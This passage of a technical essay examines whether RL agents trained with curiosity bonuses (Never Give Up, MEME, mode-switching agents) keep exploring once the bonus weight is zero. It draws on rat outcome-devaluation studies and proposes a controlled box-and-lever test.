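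It is also unclear which of MEME's changes made the second head unnecessary. Kapturowski and colleagues don't report a single-headed agent without normalization or without the trust region. Most of the new components also improved R2D2, which has no intrinsic reward, so they are not specific to interference.

Any damage to the policy at index 0 could also have gone unnoticed if the bandit selected index 1 instead. The eight games don't include Ice Hockey or Robotank, where Agent57 still had a deficit.

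*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023) keeps MEME but changes its bonus. It groups similar states into clusters and estimates how often the agent has visited each one over thousands of episodes. These counts decay slowly, so places the agent has stopped visiting can become novel again. With this bonus, MEME became the first agent to reach the end screen in Pitfall! The change improves the search for rewards but leaves open how much the policy at index 0 explores.

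### Switching heads within an episode

MEME follows one index for a whole episode. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, built an agent that turns exploration on and off many times during an episode. It extends R2D2 with a second value head for the random network distillation bonus, on a shared torso and recurrent core. In exploit mode the agent takes the action with the highest extrinsic value, and in explore mode the one with the highest intrinsic value. (In another version, explore mode consists of random actions.)

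Each head learns with its own greedy policy as the target. Because only one head acts at a time, the agent does not need to add the two values, so its extrinsic head can avoid the mistake in the two-decision example.

The simplest switching rule is blind. The agent starts exploring after a fixed number of steps, or with a fixed probability at each step. An informed rule instead uses a signal of uncertainty, which Pîslar and colleagues call the value promise discrepancy:

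$$D = \left|\,V(s_{t-k}) - R_{t-k:t} - \gamma^k V(s_t)\,\right|$$

Here $R_{t-k:t}$ is the discounted reward collected over the last k steps. Suppose the agent's value estimate was 10 five steps ago, it has collected no reward since, and the estimate is now 4. Ignoring discounting, the discrepancy is 6, which suggests that the agent predicts reward poorly in this part of the game and should explore it.

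The typical size of this signal varies between games and during training, so no fixed threshold would work everywhere. The agent therefore compares the signal with its recent values and adjusts the probability of switching to meet a target rate, such as once every 100 steps. Pîslar and colleagues call this homeostasis. Exploration then lasts for 1, 10 or 100 steps, or for a length that a bandit picks. In a symmetric variant, the agent uses the same kind of rule to switch in both directions.

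The mode-switching agents trained for about 2 billion frames on seven Atari games, with three runs each. Switching within episodes gave better overall scores than choosing a mode separately at every step or once per episode. High scores usually required exploring far less than half the time. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the best results came from the symmetric informed variant, which explores a great deal.

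Unlike MEME's scores, these come from a policy that gives curiosity no weight. A separate evaluator plays whole episodes using only the extrinsic head, without switching or random actions. The scores therefore show that a policy can still benefit from exploration during training once the exploration is switched off, but not whether any habit of exploring remains.

The training episodes, in which the agent does switch back, could be more informative. Pîslar and colleagues report when exploration starts, how long it lasts and what share of the episode it takes up. They don't report how the agent behaves once the extrinsic head regains control, such as whether it returns to its usual route or keeps visiting new rooms.

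Pîslar and colleagues trained one version that always exploits but still learns to predict the intrinsic reward. It scores differently from an always-exploiting agent with no intrinsic head, so learning about novelty might affect a policy that never acts on it. But the two agents also use slightly different learning rules, and Pîslar and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

### What remains after the switch

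Even if the extrinsic head has no exploration habit at all, its behavior after a switch depends on where exploration has taken the agent. Let π be the exploit policy and μ the explore policy. Write $d_n^\mu(s)$ for the probability of being in state s after n steps of exploring, and $d_n^\pi(s)$ for the same probability after n steps of exploiting. The expected future scores from that point are

$$\sum_s d_n^\mu(s)\,V_e^\pi(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_s d_n^\pi(s)\,V_e^\pi(s)$$

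Both sums contain the same policy and values. They differ only in the states, but that difference can change both the score and the route.

Suppose a game has a few coins near the entrance and a treasure far beyond them. At the entrance, the extrinsic head may value the coins more because discounting shrinks the value of the distant treasure. After 100 steps of exploring, the agent may be close enough for the treasure to be worth more than the coins. It then enters a room it would never have entered by exploiting alone, but it does so to earn extrinsic reward. Exploring could also leave the agent somewhere the extrinsic head has rarely trained, where the agent wanders because the head's value estimates are poor.

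The state includes more than the agent's position. While exploring, the agent may have lost a life or picked up a key, and its recurrent core still holds a summary of what happened. Turning off the intrinsic head doesn't undo these changes, but starting a new episode does, so they don't affect the evaluator's scores.

Pîslar and colleagues point out that alternating between the two modes can take the agent to states that neither policy alone would reach from the start of an episode. They expected this distribution shift to require a correction during learning, but an agent without one did equally well or slightly better. They also compared agents that differed only in whether training episodes began in explore or exploit mode. Starting in explore mode reliably gave a higher final score in some games and a lower one in others.

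Later designs differ in what controls the switch between exploring and exploiting. *An Autonomous Non-monolithic Agent with Multi-mode Exploration based on Options Framework* (2023) describes an agent that chooses among several exploration policies and an exploitation policy. *A Non-Monolithic Policy Approach of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes separate agents for exploring and exploiting, with a controller that picks which one acts.

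The agent in *Learning When to Switch* (2025) explores a maze in a spiral, then switches to A\*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, to reach the goal. It learns how much of the maze, between 20% and 60%, to cover before switching. A\* is a fixed procedure, so it can't learn to explore. Exploration can still affect its route, which depends on the walls the agent has discovered and the square where the spiral stopped.

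## How to tell a leftover exploration habit from useful exploration

An agent that explores at weight zero may do so because exploring helps it score, or because training with curiosity left a habit that is no longer useful. Psychologists face much the same problem with a rat that keeps pressing a lever, and their standard procedure for it is outcome devaluation.

### Making the reward worthless

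*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the usual test for a habit. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets worthless, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. They put the rats back with the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. If the rats press less than before, they were working for the pellet, but if they press just as much, the pressing counts as a habit.

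*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes Adams's discovery that devaluing the food reduced rats' lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training. In experiments of this kind, where rats can press freely for long sessions, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*).

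Daw and colleagues explain habits as cached values. Suppose pressing a lever delivers a pellet worth 1. An animal that has learned by bootstrapping stores a value of 1 for pressing the lever, with no record of where that value came from. When the pellet becomes worthless, the stored value is still 1, so the animal keeps pressing. An animal that plans works through the sequence from lever to pellet, finds that the pellet is worthless, and stops.

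In this model, the brain has both a planning system and a cached-value system, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of scarce experience, so it dominates early. But every extra step of planning adds error, so after long training the cached value can become more reliable for an action several steps from the reward. The model fits a finding that rats with damaged dopamine input to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. It also fits weaker evidence that entering the magazine, the last step before the food, stays sensitive for longer than pressing the lever.

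### Habits that fail to appear

Overtraining does not reliably produce habits. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the pellets had been paired with illness, a sign that pressing had not become a habit. Rats that could press freely had formed a habit after about a third as many rewarded presses. Predictability seems to have mattered more than repetition. The rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but stayed sensitive to the pellet's value when only half the tones did.

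Other experiments don't show a steady progression to habit either. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation, so insensitivity can come before sensitivity as well as after it. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to alcohol.

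The evidence that overtraining creates habits is even weaker in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory, including efforts to replicate the one study in which overtraining had worked. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used a different test, in which pressing a key starts to make the reward less likely. In three preregistered experiments, people trained for three days reduced their key presses as much as a less-trained control group did.

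*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for anyone testing an agent. Earlier researchers had found that many people kept pressing for a snack even after eating it until they were full, and concluded that they had formed habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that the snack was still worth something to people who were full, so they replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss.

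Of 107 participants, 71 then clearly changed their behavior. The other 36 changed less, and more of them came from the group with one day of training (24 of 55) than from the group with three (12 of 52). Overtraining should produce the opposite pattern. These 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did. A reanalysis of data from two snack studies showed a similar link between incomplete devaluation and apparent habit, so people who seem to act out of habit may still want the reward.

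### How far the comparison with β = 0 goes

A critic trained by bootstrapping stores what Daw and colleagues call a cached value. If it stores a single number per action, setting β to zero in the reward formula after training is a kind of devaluation that doesn't change the behavior. Testing with fixed parameters corresponds to withholding the pellets, because neither the agent nor the animal learns from the test.

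But an agent of this kind has no planning system that could respond to devaluation. It would fail the test however long it had trained, so failure doesn't show how strong the habit is. The same is true of an actor trained with a bonus, as in Random Network Distillation. A critic with separate heads is an intermediate case, because it responds to a new β immediately but uses values estimated for the old policy.

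Selecting index 0 in Never Give Up is different because the network has received that index throughout training, always with a weight of zero on novelty. A closer comparison is a rat trained with 32 tones, one of which has always meant that the pellets are worthless. If the rat presses during that tone, it has carried over behavior from the other tones rather than failed to notice a change. Either it can't tell the tones apart well enough or it hasn't had enough training with that one.

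In the rat's test, the devalued pellet was the only known reason to press. An agent whose intrinsic reward weight is set to zero can still earn game score, and exploring may help it do so. Continued exploration therefore can't be called a habit until one has ruled out that it serves the score.

Animal researchers also often make the outcome unpleasant, whereas setting β = 0 only makes novelty neutral. An agent loses nothing by wandering if no other behavior would earn it more reward. For the test to be as demanding as the one with poisoned pellets, exploring has to reduce the agent's reward.

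Finally, the devaluation may be incomplete, because even at index 0 Never Give Up still receives the previous step's intrinsic reward as an input. Exploration that seems persistent could then depend on a signal the experimenter forgot to switch off.

### Curiosity alone can produce a good score

A high score with the intrinsic reward weight at zero doesn't show that the agent has stopped exploring and started playing for points, because agents that were never rewarded for points can also score high.

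Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Never Give Up on its intrinsic reward alone and tested it on five games with frequent rewards. Its average score was above the human reference, but scores varied widely between games. It scored 383 points in Breakout, a human-normalized score of about 1,320%, and −8.4 in Pong, or about 35%.

The Pong score is close to the scores (−9.7 and −9.4) of the curious policies that were also rewarded for points. With that much curiosity in the reward, the points seem to have made little difference to how the agent played Pong. But in Breakout, an agent could score far above human level while pursuing only novelty, so a good Breakout score at weight zero is not evidence that novelty no longer affects how the agent plays.

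Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the same kind of experiment in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Their intrinsic reward was the error in predicting features of the next image. They also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm, because in some games an agent can score highly just by staying alive. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only with 1 for every step alive would learn to score highly.

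The curious agents collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games when their features came from a trained network, and in 70% when they came from a random network. Burda and colleagues say the score in Breakout rises because each brick hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, while losing brings back the familiar full wall. They also suspect that game designers lay out their games so that exploring leads players through the task.

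In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the paper's curious agents scored worse than even random play. Never Give Up also does badly in Ice Hockey when its intrinsic reward weight is zero, which makes the game more useful than Breakout for testing persistence. If curiosity and scoring lead to the same behavior, a behavioral test can't show which of them the agent learned from.

### Task reward alone can produce exploration

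Exploration is also unreliable evidence of curiosity. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents to maximize task reward, with no bonus for novelty, and found that the agents still sought information when it would increase their reward later.

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to require a task that repeats, a memory that spans episodes, and training that credits an action with rewards from later episodes. Their agent is a language model with 3 billion parameters, adapted to take in recent actions and rewards and output action values. In one task, it chooses among three bandit arms whose payout rates stay fixed for a block of episodes and then change. In another, it crosses a small frozen lake, a grid with holes whose layout also stays fixed for a block.

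They removed these one at a time. In the table, 0 is the average of random play and 1 that of an agent that knows the answer:

| Condition | Bandit | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |

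Without repetition, the agents did about as badly as random play. Shrinking the memory also lowered scores, though the bandit needs much less memory than the lake, and the bandit score collapsed only at 32 tokens. Ignoring rewards from later episodes lowered the lake score to 0.41 but made little difference in the bandit. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's outputs vary with its messy record of past play, almost as if it were sampling from its uncertainty about each arm. This would produce unplanned exploration of the arms.

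The scores are indirect evidence of exploration, because an agent can also improve by making better use of the randomly played episodes that the researchers put in its memory before each test. Records of where the agent went are more direct evidence. Over ten trials on one lake, it spent about 9% of its time on squares with holes in the first three episodes, and 0.2% from the eighth episode on. It also reached the goal more often as the episodes went on.

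The study shows that a trained agent can explore for the sake of the task alone, so exploration when the intrinsic reward's weight is zero needn't come from curiosity. It doesn't show that an agent without a bonus would find the treasure in Pitfall!, because the training data consisted entirely of random play and these agents never had to discover anything in order to learn.

How likely test-time exploration is to be useful depends on the task. An Atari game has the same rooms in every episode, so a well-trained agent has little left to discover, and wandering is harder to justify. In a maze that changes between episodes, even an agent trained without intrinsic reward should explore at the start. Only a comparison with such an agent can show how much exploration the task itself requires.

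### Measuring information instead of movement

A test also needs a measure of exploration, and the agent's own bonus is a poor one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives the example of a machine with an alarm. The agent can earn its bonus by switching on a display of random digits and colors instead of inspecting the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring. It already knows the display's rule, so it learns nothing by watching.

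The paper works out what a perfect maximizer of each intrinsic reward would do. With a count-based bonus, in runs of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy chooses the display because the display keeps producing less familiar observations. A reward for surprising observations leads to the same choice. Empowerment, which rewards influence over future observations, does too because the agent's buttons affect the digits. Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which world the agent is in, favors inspecting the machine for any discount factor below 1.

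Rewarding changes in belief can favor the less informative option. In another example, one option reveals four random bits at once, and the other reveals only three of them, one at a time. Two of the rewards for belief change give a higher total for the three bits, because several small changes can add up to more than one large one. Information gain is higher for all four. With finitely many possible worlds, each given some initial probability, the paper proves that total information gain without discounting is always higher for a strictly more informative policy. These results concern exact optima, and the paper trains no agents.

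This makes information gain a good yardstick for a small task designed for the purpose:

$$I(\pi) = H(\text{world}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[H(\text{world} \mid \text{record})\right]$$

Here H is the uncertainty in bits, and the record is everything the agent did and observed in one episode. If each of eight closed boxes holds a red or a blue card with equal chance, opening three of them gives 3 bits of information, while pacing in front of an open box gives none.

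The measure describes what someone could learn from the record, not what the agent retains. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* gives an extreme example, in which agents had to find an invisible path by trial and error, returning to the start after each wrong step. With an episodic bonus, one type of network's success rate rose from 17% to 63%, but a network without memory, which couldn't remember the information it gathered, fell from 6% to almost zero.

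For Atari, nobody can list all the possible worlds, so a test would need cruder measures, such as the number of different rooms or positions visited. Researchers should identify rooms and positions from the game's internal state, since a flickering background can make the same room look new.

### A task that separates the two

A small invented task can separate useful from useless exploration. Eight boxes stand along a corridor that ends at two levers. One lever gives 1 point and the other gives nothing, and the agent may pull only one. One marked box shows which lever gives the point. The other seven contain red or blue cards that affect nothing. The agent loses 0.01 points for each box it opens and nothing for waiting. Every episode lasts 200 steps, and the boxes' contents change randomly between episodes.

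| Behavior | Information gained | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever without opening a box | up to 1 bit, from the lever | 0.50 |
| Open the marked box, then pull | 1 bit | 0.99 |
| Open all eight boxes, then pull | 8 bits | 0.92 |

The best policy for the task explores, but only once. An agent with a leftover exploration habit would open the other boxes too. It would gather up to seven useless bits and lose only 0.07 points, which noise in the scores could easily hide. A strongly curious policy should open everything, because Never Give Up's bonus at index 31 is at least 0.095 per step and rises for unfamiliar views.

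Episodes here have a fixed length, which avoids the ambiguity of the random coin experiment, where collecting the coin ended the episode. A curious agent can collect the point and keep exploring, so failing to pull the right lever suggests a learning problem.

The penalty needs to be chosen carefully because it can stop the never-curious agent from learning at all. In the invisible-path task, the researchers added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The best policy stayed the same, but every network trained without a bonus fell to a success rate of zero. With a bonus, two of the networks still succeeded in 55% to 59% of episodes. If the never-curious agent never learned to open a box, any other agent would look curious by comparison. One remedy is to add a small reward for opening the marked box in every version of the task. On the invisible path, a reward for forward progress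 raised the success rates of the two best bonus-free networks to 67% and 75%.

The experiment should also include a version with no penalty for opening boxes, since unpenalized habits are the most likely to persist.

### The comparison and its controls

The test would train a version of Never Give Up on this task in the usual way and then run it at index 0. The never-curious baseline would have the same network, 32 indices and number of training frames, but an intrinsic weight of zero at every index. In both agents, the policy at index 0 would then get the same fraction of the data and share a network with 31 other policies. R2D2 is a less exact baseline because it has far more data for learning the task.

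All indices would need the same discount factor. In the published agent, a delay of 20 steps reduces the value of a reward by 6% at index 0 and by 18% at index 31. That difference alone could change how many boxes the agent opens before it reaches the levers.

The intrinsic reward input is harder to deal with, because setting it to zero at test time would give the network a value that Never Give Up's bonus never takes once computed, and that alone could cause strange behavior. It would be better to hide the input during a random half of the training episodes, in both agents, with a separate signal to mark when it is hidden. The test can then run with the input shown, hidden, or copied from a different episode. If the agent opens extra boxes only when the input is shown, it is responding to a novelty signal, but if it also opens them when the input is hidden, the tendency doesn't depend on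 that signal.

Each agent should be tested at the end of training and not at its best moment, with parameters fixed and random actions turned off. Ten training runs per version, as in the invisible-path study, would be better than the three behind most of the Atari scores. The main result would be how many unmarked boxes the two zero-weight policies open, alongside their scores:

| Unmarked boxes opened, compared with the baseline | Score, compared with the baseline | Most likely explanation |
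|---|---|---|
| More, even with the novelty input hidden | Same or lower | Leftover exploration habit |
| More, but only with the novelty input shown | Same or lower | Response to a signal left switched on |
| About the same | Higher | Useful behavior learned with curiosity's help |
| About the same | Lower | Interference or too little training |
| About the same | About the same | No lasting effect on this task |

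A network that had learned the task badly might open boxes at random, which would also raise the count in the first row. The agent's choice of boxes can help distinguish this from a habit of seeking novelty. Random opening would often miss the marked box and would include boxes that are already open, if the agent can try them again, while a novelty-seeking habit should lead the agent to new boxes. Training another copy with a separate network for index 0 would then show whether the habit came through shared parameters.

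Bouton's review reports that rats' habits weaken when their surroundings change, and that a new context can make the rats sensitive to the reward's value again. An agent's habit might likewise be tied to familiar rooms, so the test should include both the training corridor and one with a new layout or new colors. If the agent doesn't explore the new corridor, it may still have a habit of exploring the old one.

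### Timing the decay

If the zero-weight policy does open extra boxes, continued training can show how long this lasts. The experimenter sets all 32 weights to zero, keeps training both agents, and tests them at intervals. Let $U_0(t)$ be the number of unmarked boxes opened by the formerly curious agent after t further frames, and $U_b(t)$ the number opened by the baseline. The excess is

$$E(t) = U_0(t) - U_b(t)$$

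If the excess starts at 6 boxes and falls to 3 after 10 million frames, its half-life is 10 million frames, provided it keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate. Subtracting the baseline matters because the baseline also continues to learn.

This part measures how much training on the task it takes to remove the behavior. It has no equivalent in the animal test, which withholds the outcome to avoid new learning. How quickly the behavior disappears should depend on the penalty for it. With a penalty of 0.01 per box, waiting has a slightly higher value than opening another box, but an error of 0.01 in the network's estimates is enough to hide the difference. With no penalty, the two actions have equal value, so the task reward gives the agent no incentive to stop.

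The replay buffer could also affect the result. Games played by the formerly curious policies contain many examples of opening boxes, now without intrinsic reward, and these may speed up the correction. Running the continued training with and without the old games would show how much they help. An actor trained on the mixed reward would also be worth testing in the same way, since its behavior persists at first by construction and only the rate of decay is informative.

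### How much of this has been done

The papers on Never Give Up, Agent57 and MEME don't report a test of this kind. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues come closest, with the comparisons behind the five patterns of Atari scores. These comparisons include a baseline trained without intrinsic reward but lack the other main controls, and the paper doesn't report continued training with every intrinsic-reward weight set to zero.

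Other studies supply some of the missing parts. The invisible-path experiments include controls trained without intrinsic reward, ten runs per setting and a penalty for exploring, but they mainly measure success, and the agents trained with a bonus have no separate zero-weight policy to select. In Hallway, where exploring past the goal reduces reward, Schäfer and colleagues trained a separate task policy, but they again compared returns. Rentschler and Roberts recorded where their agents went, but none of those agents had been trained with intrinsic reward. The nearest evidence on decay comes from Punjwani and Goldblum's language models. The student models kept giving more varied answers through 100 updates without a bonus, but that variety was useful.
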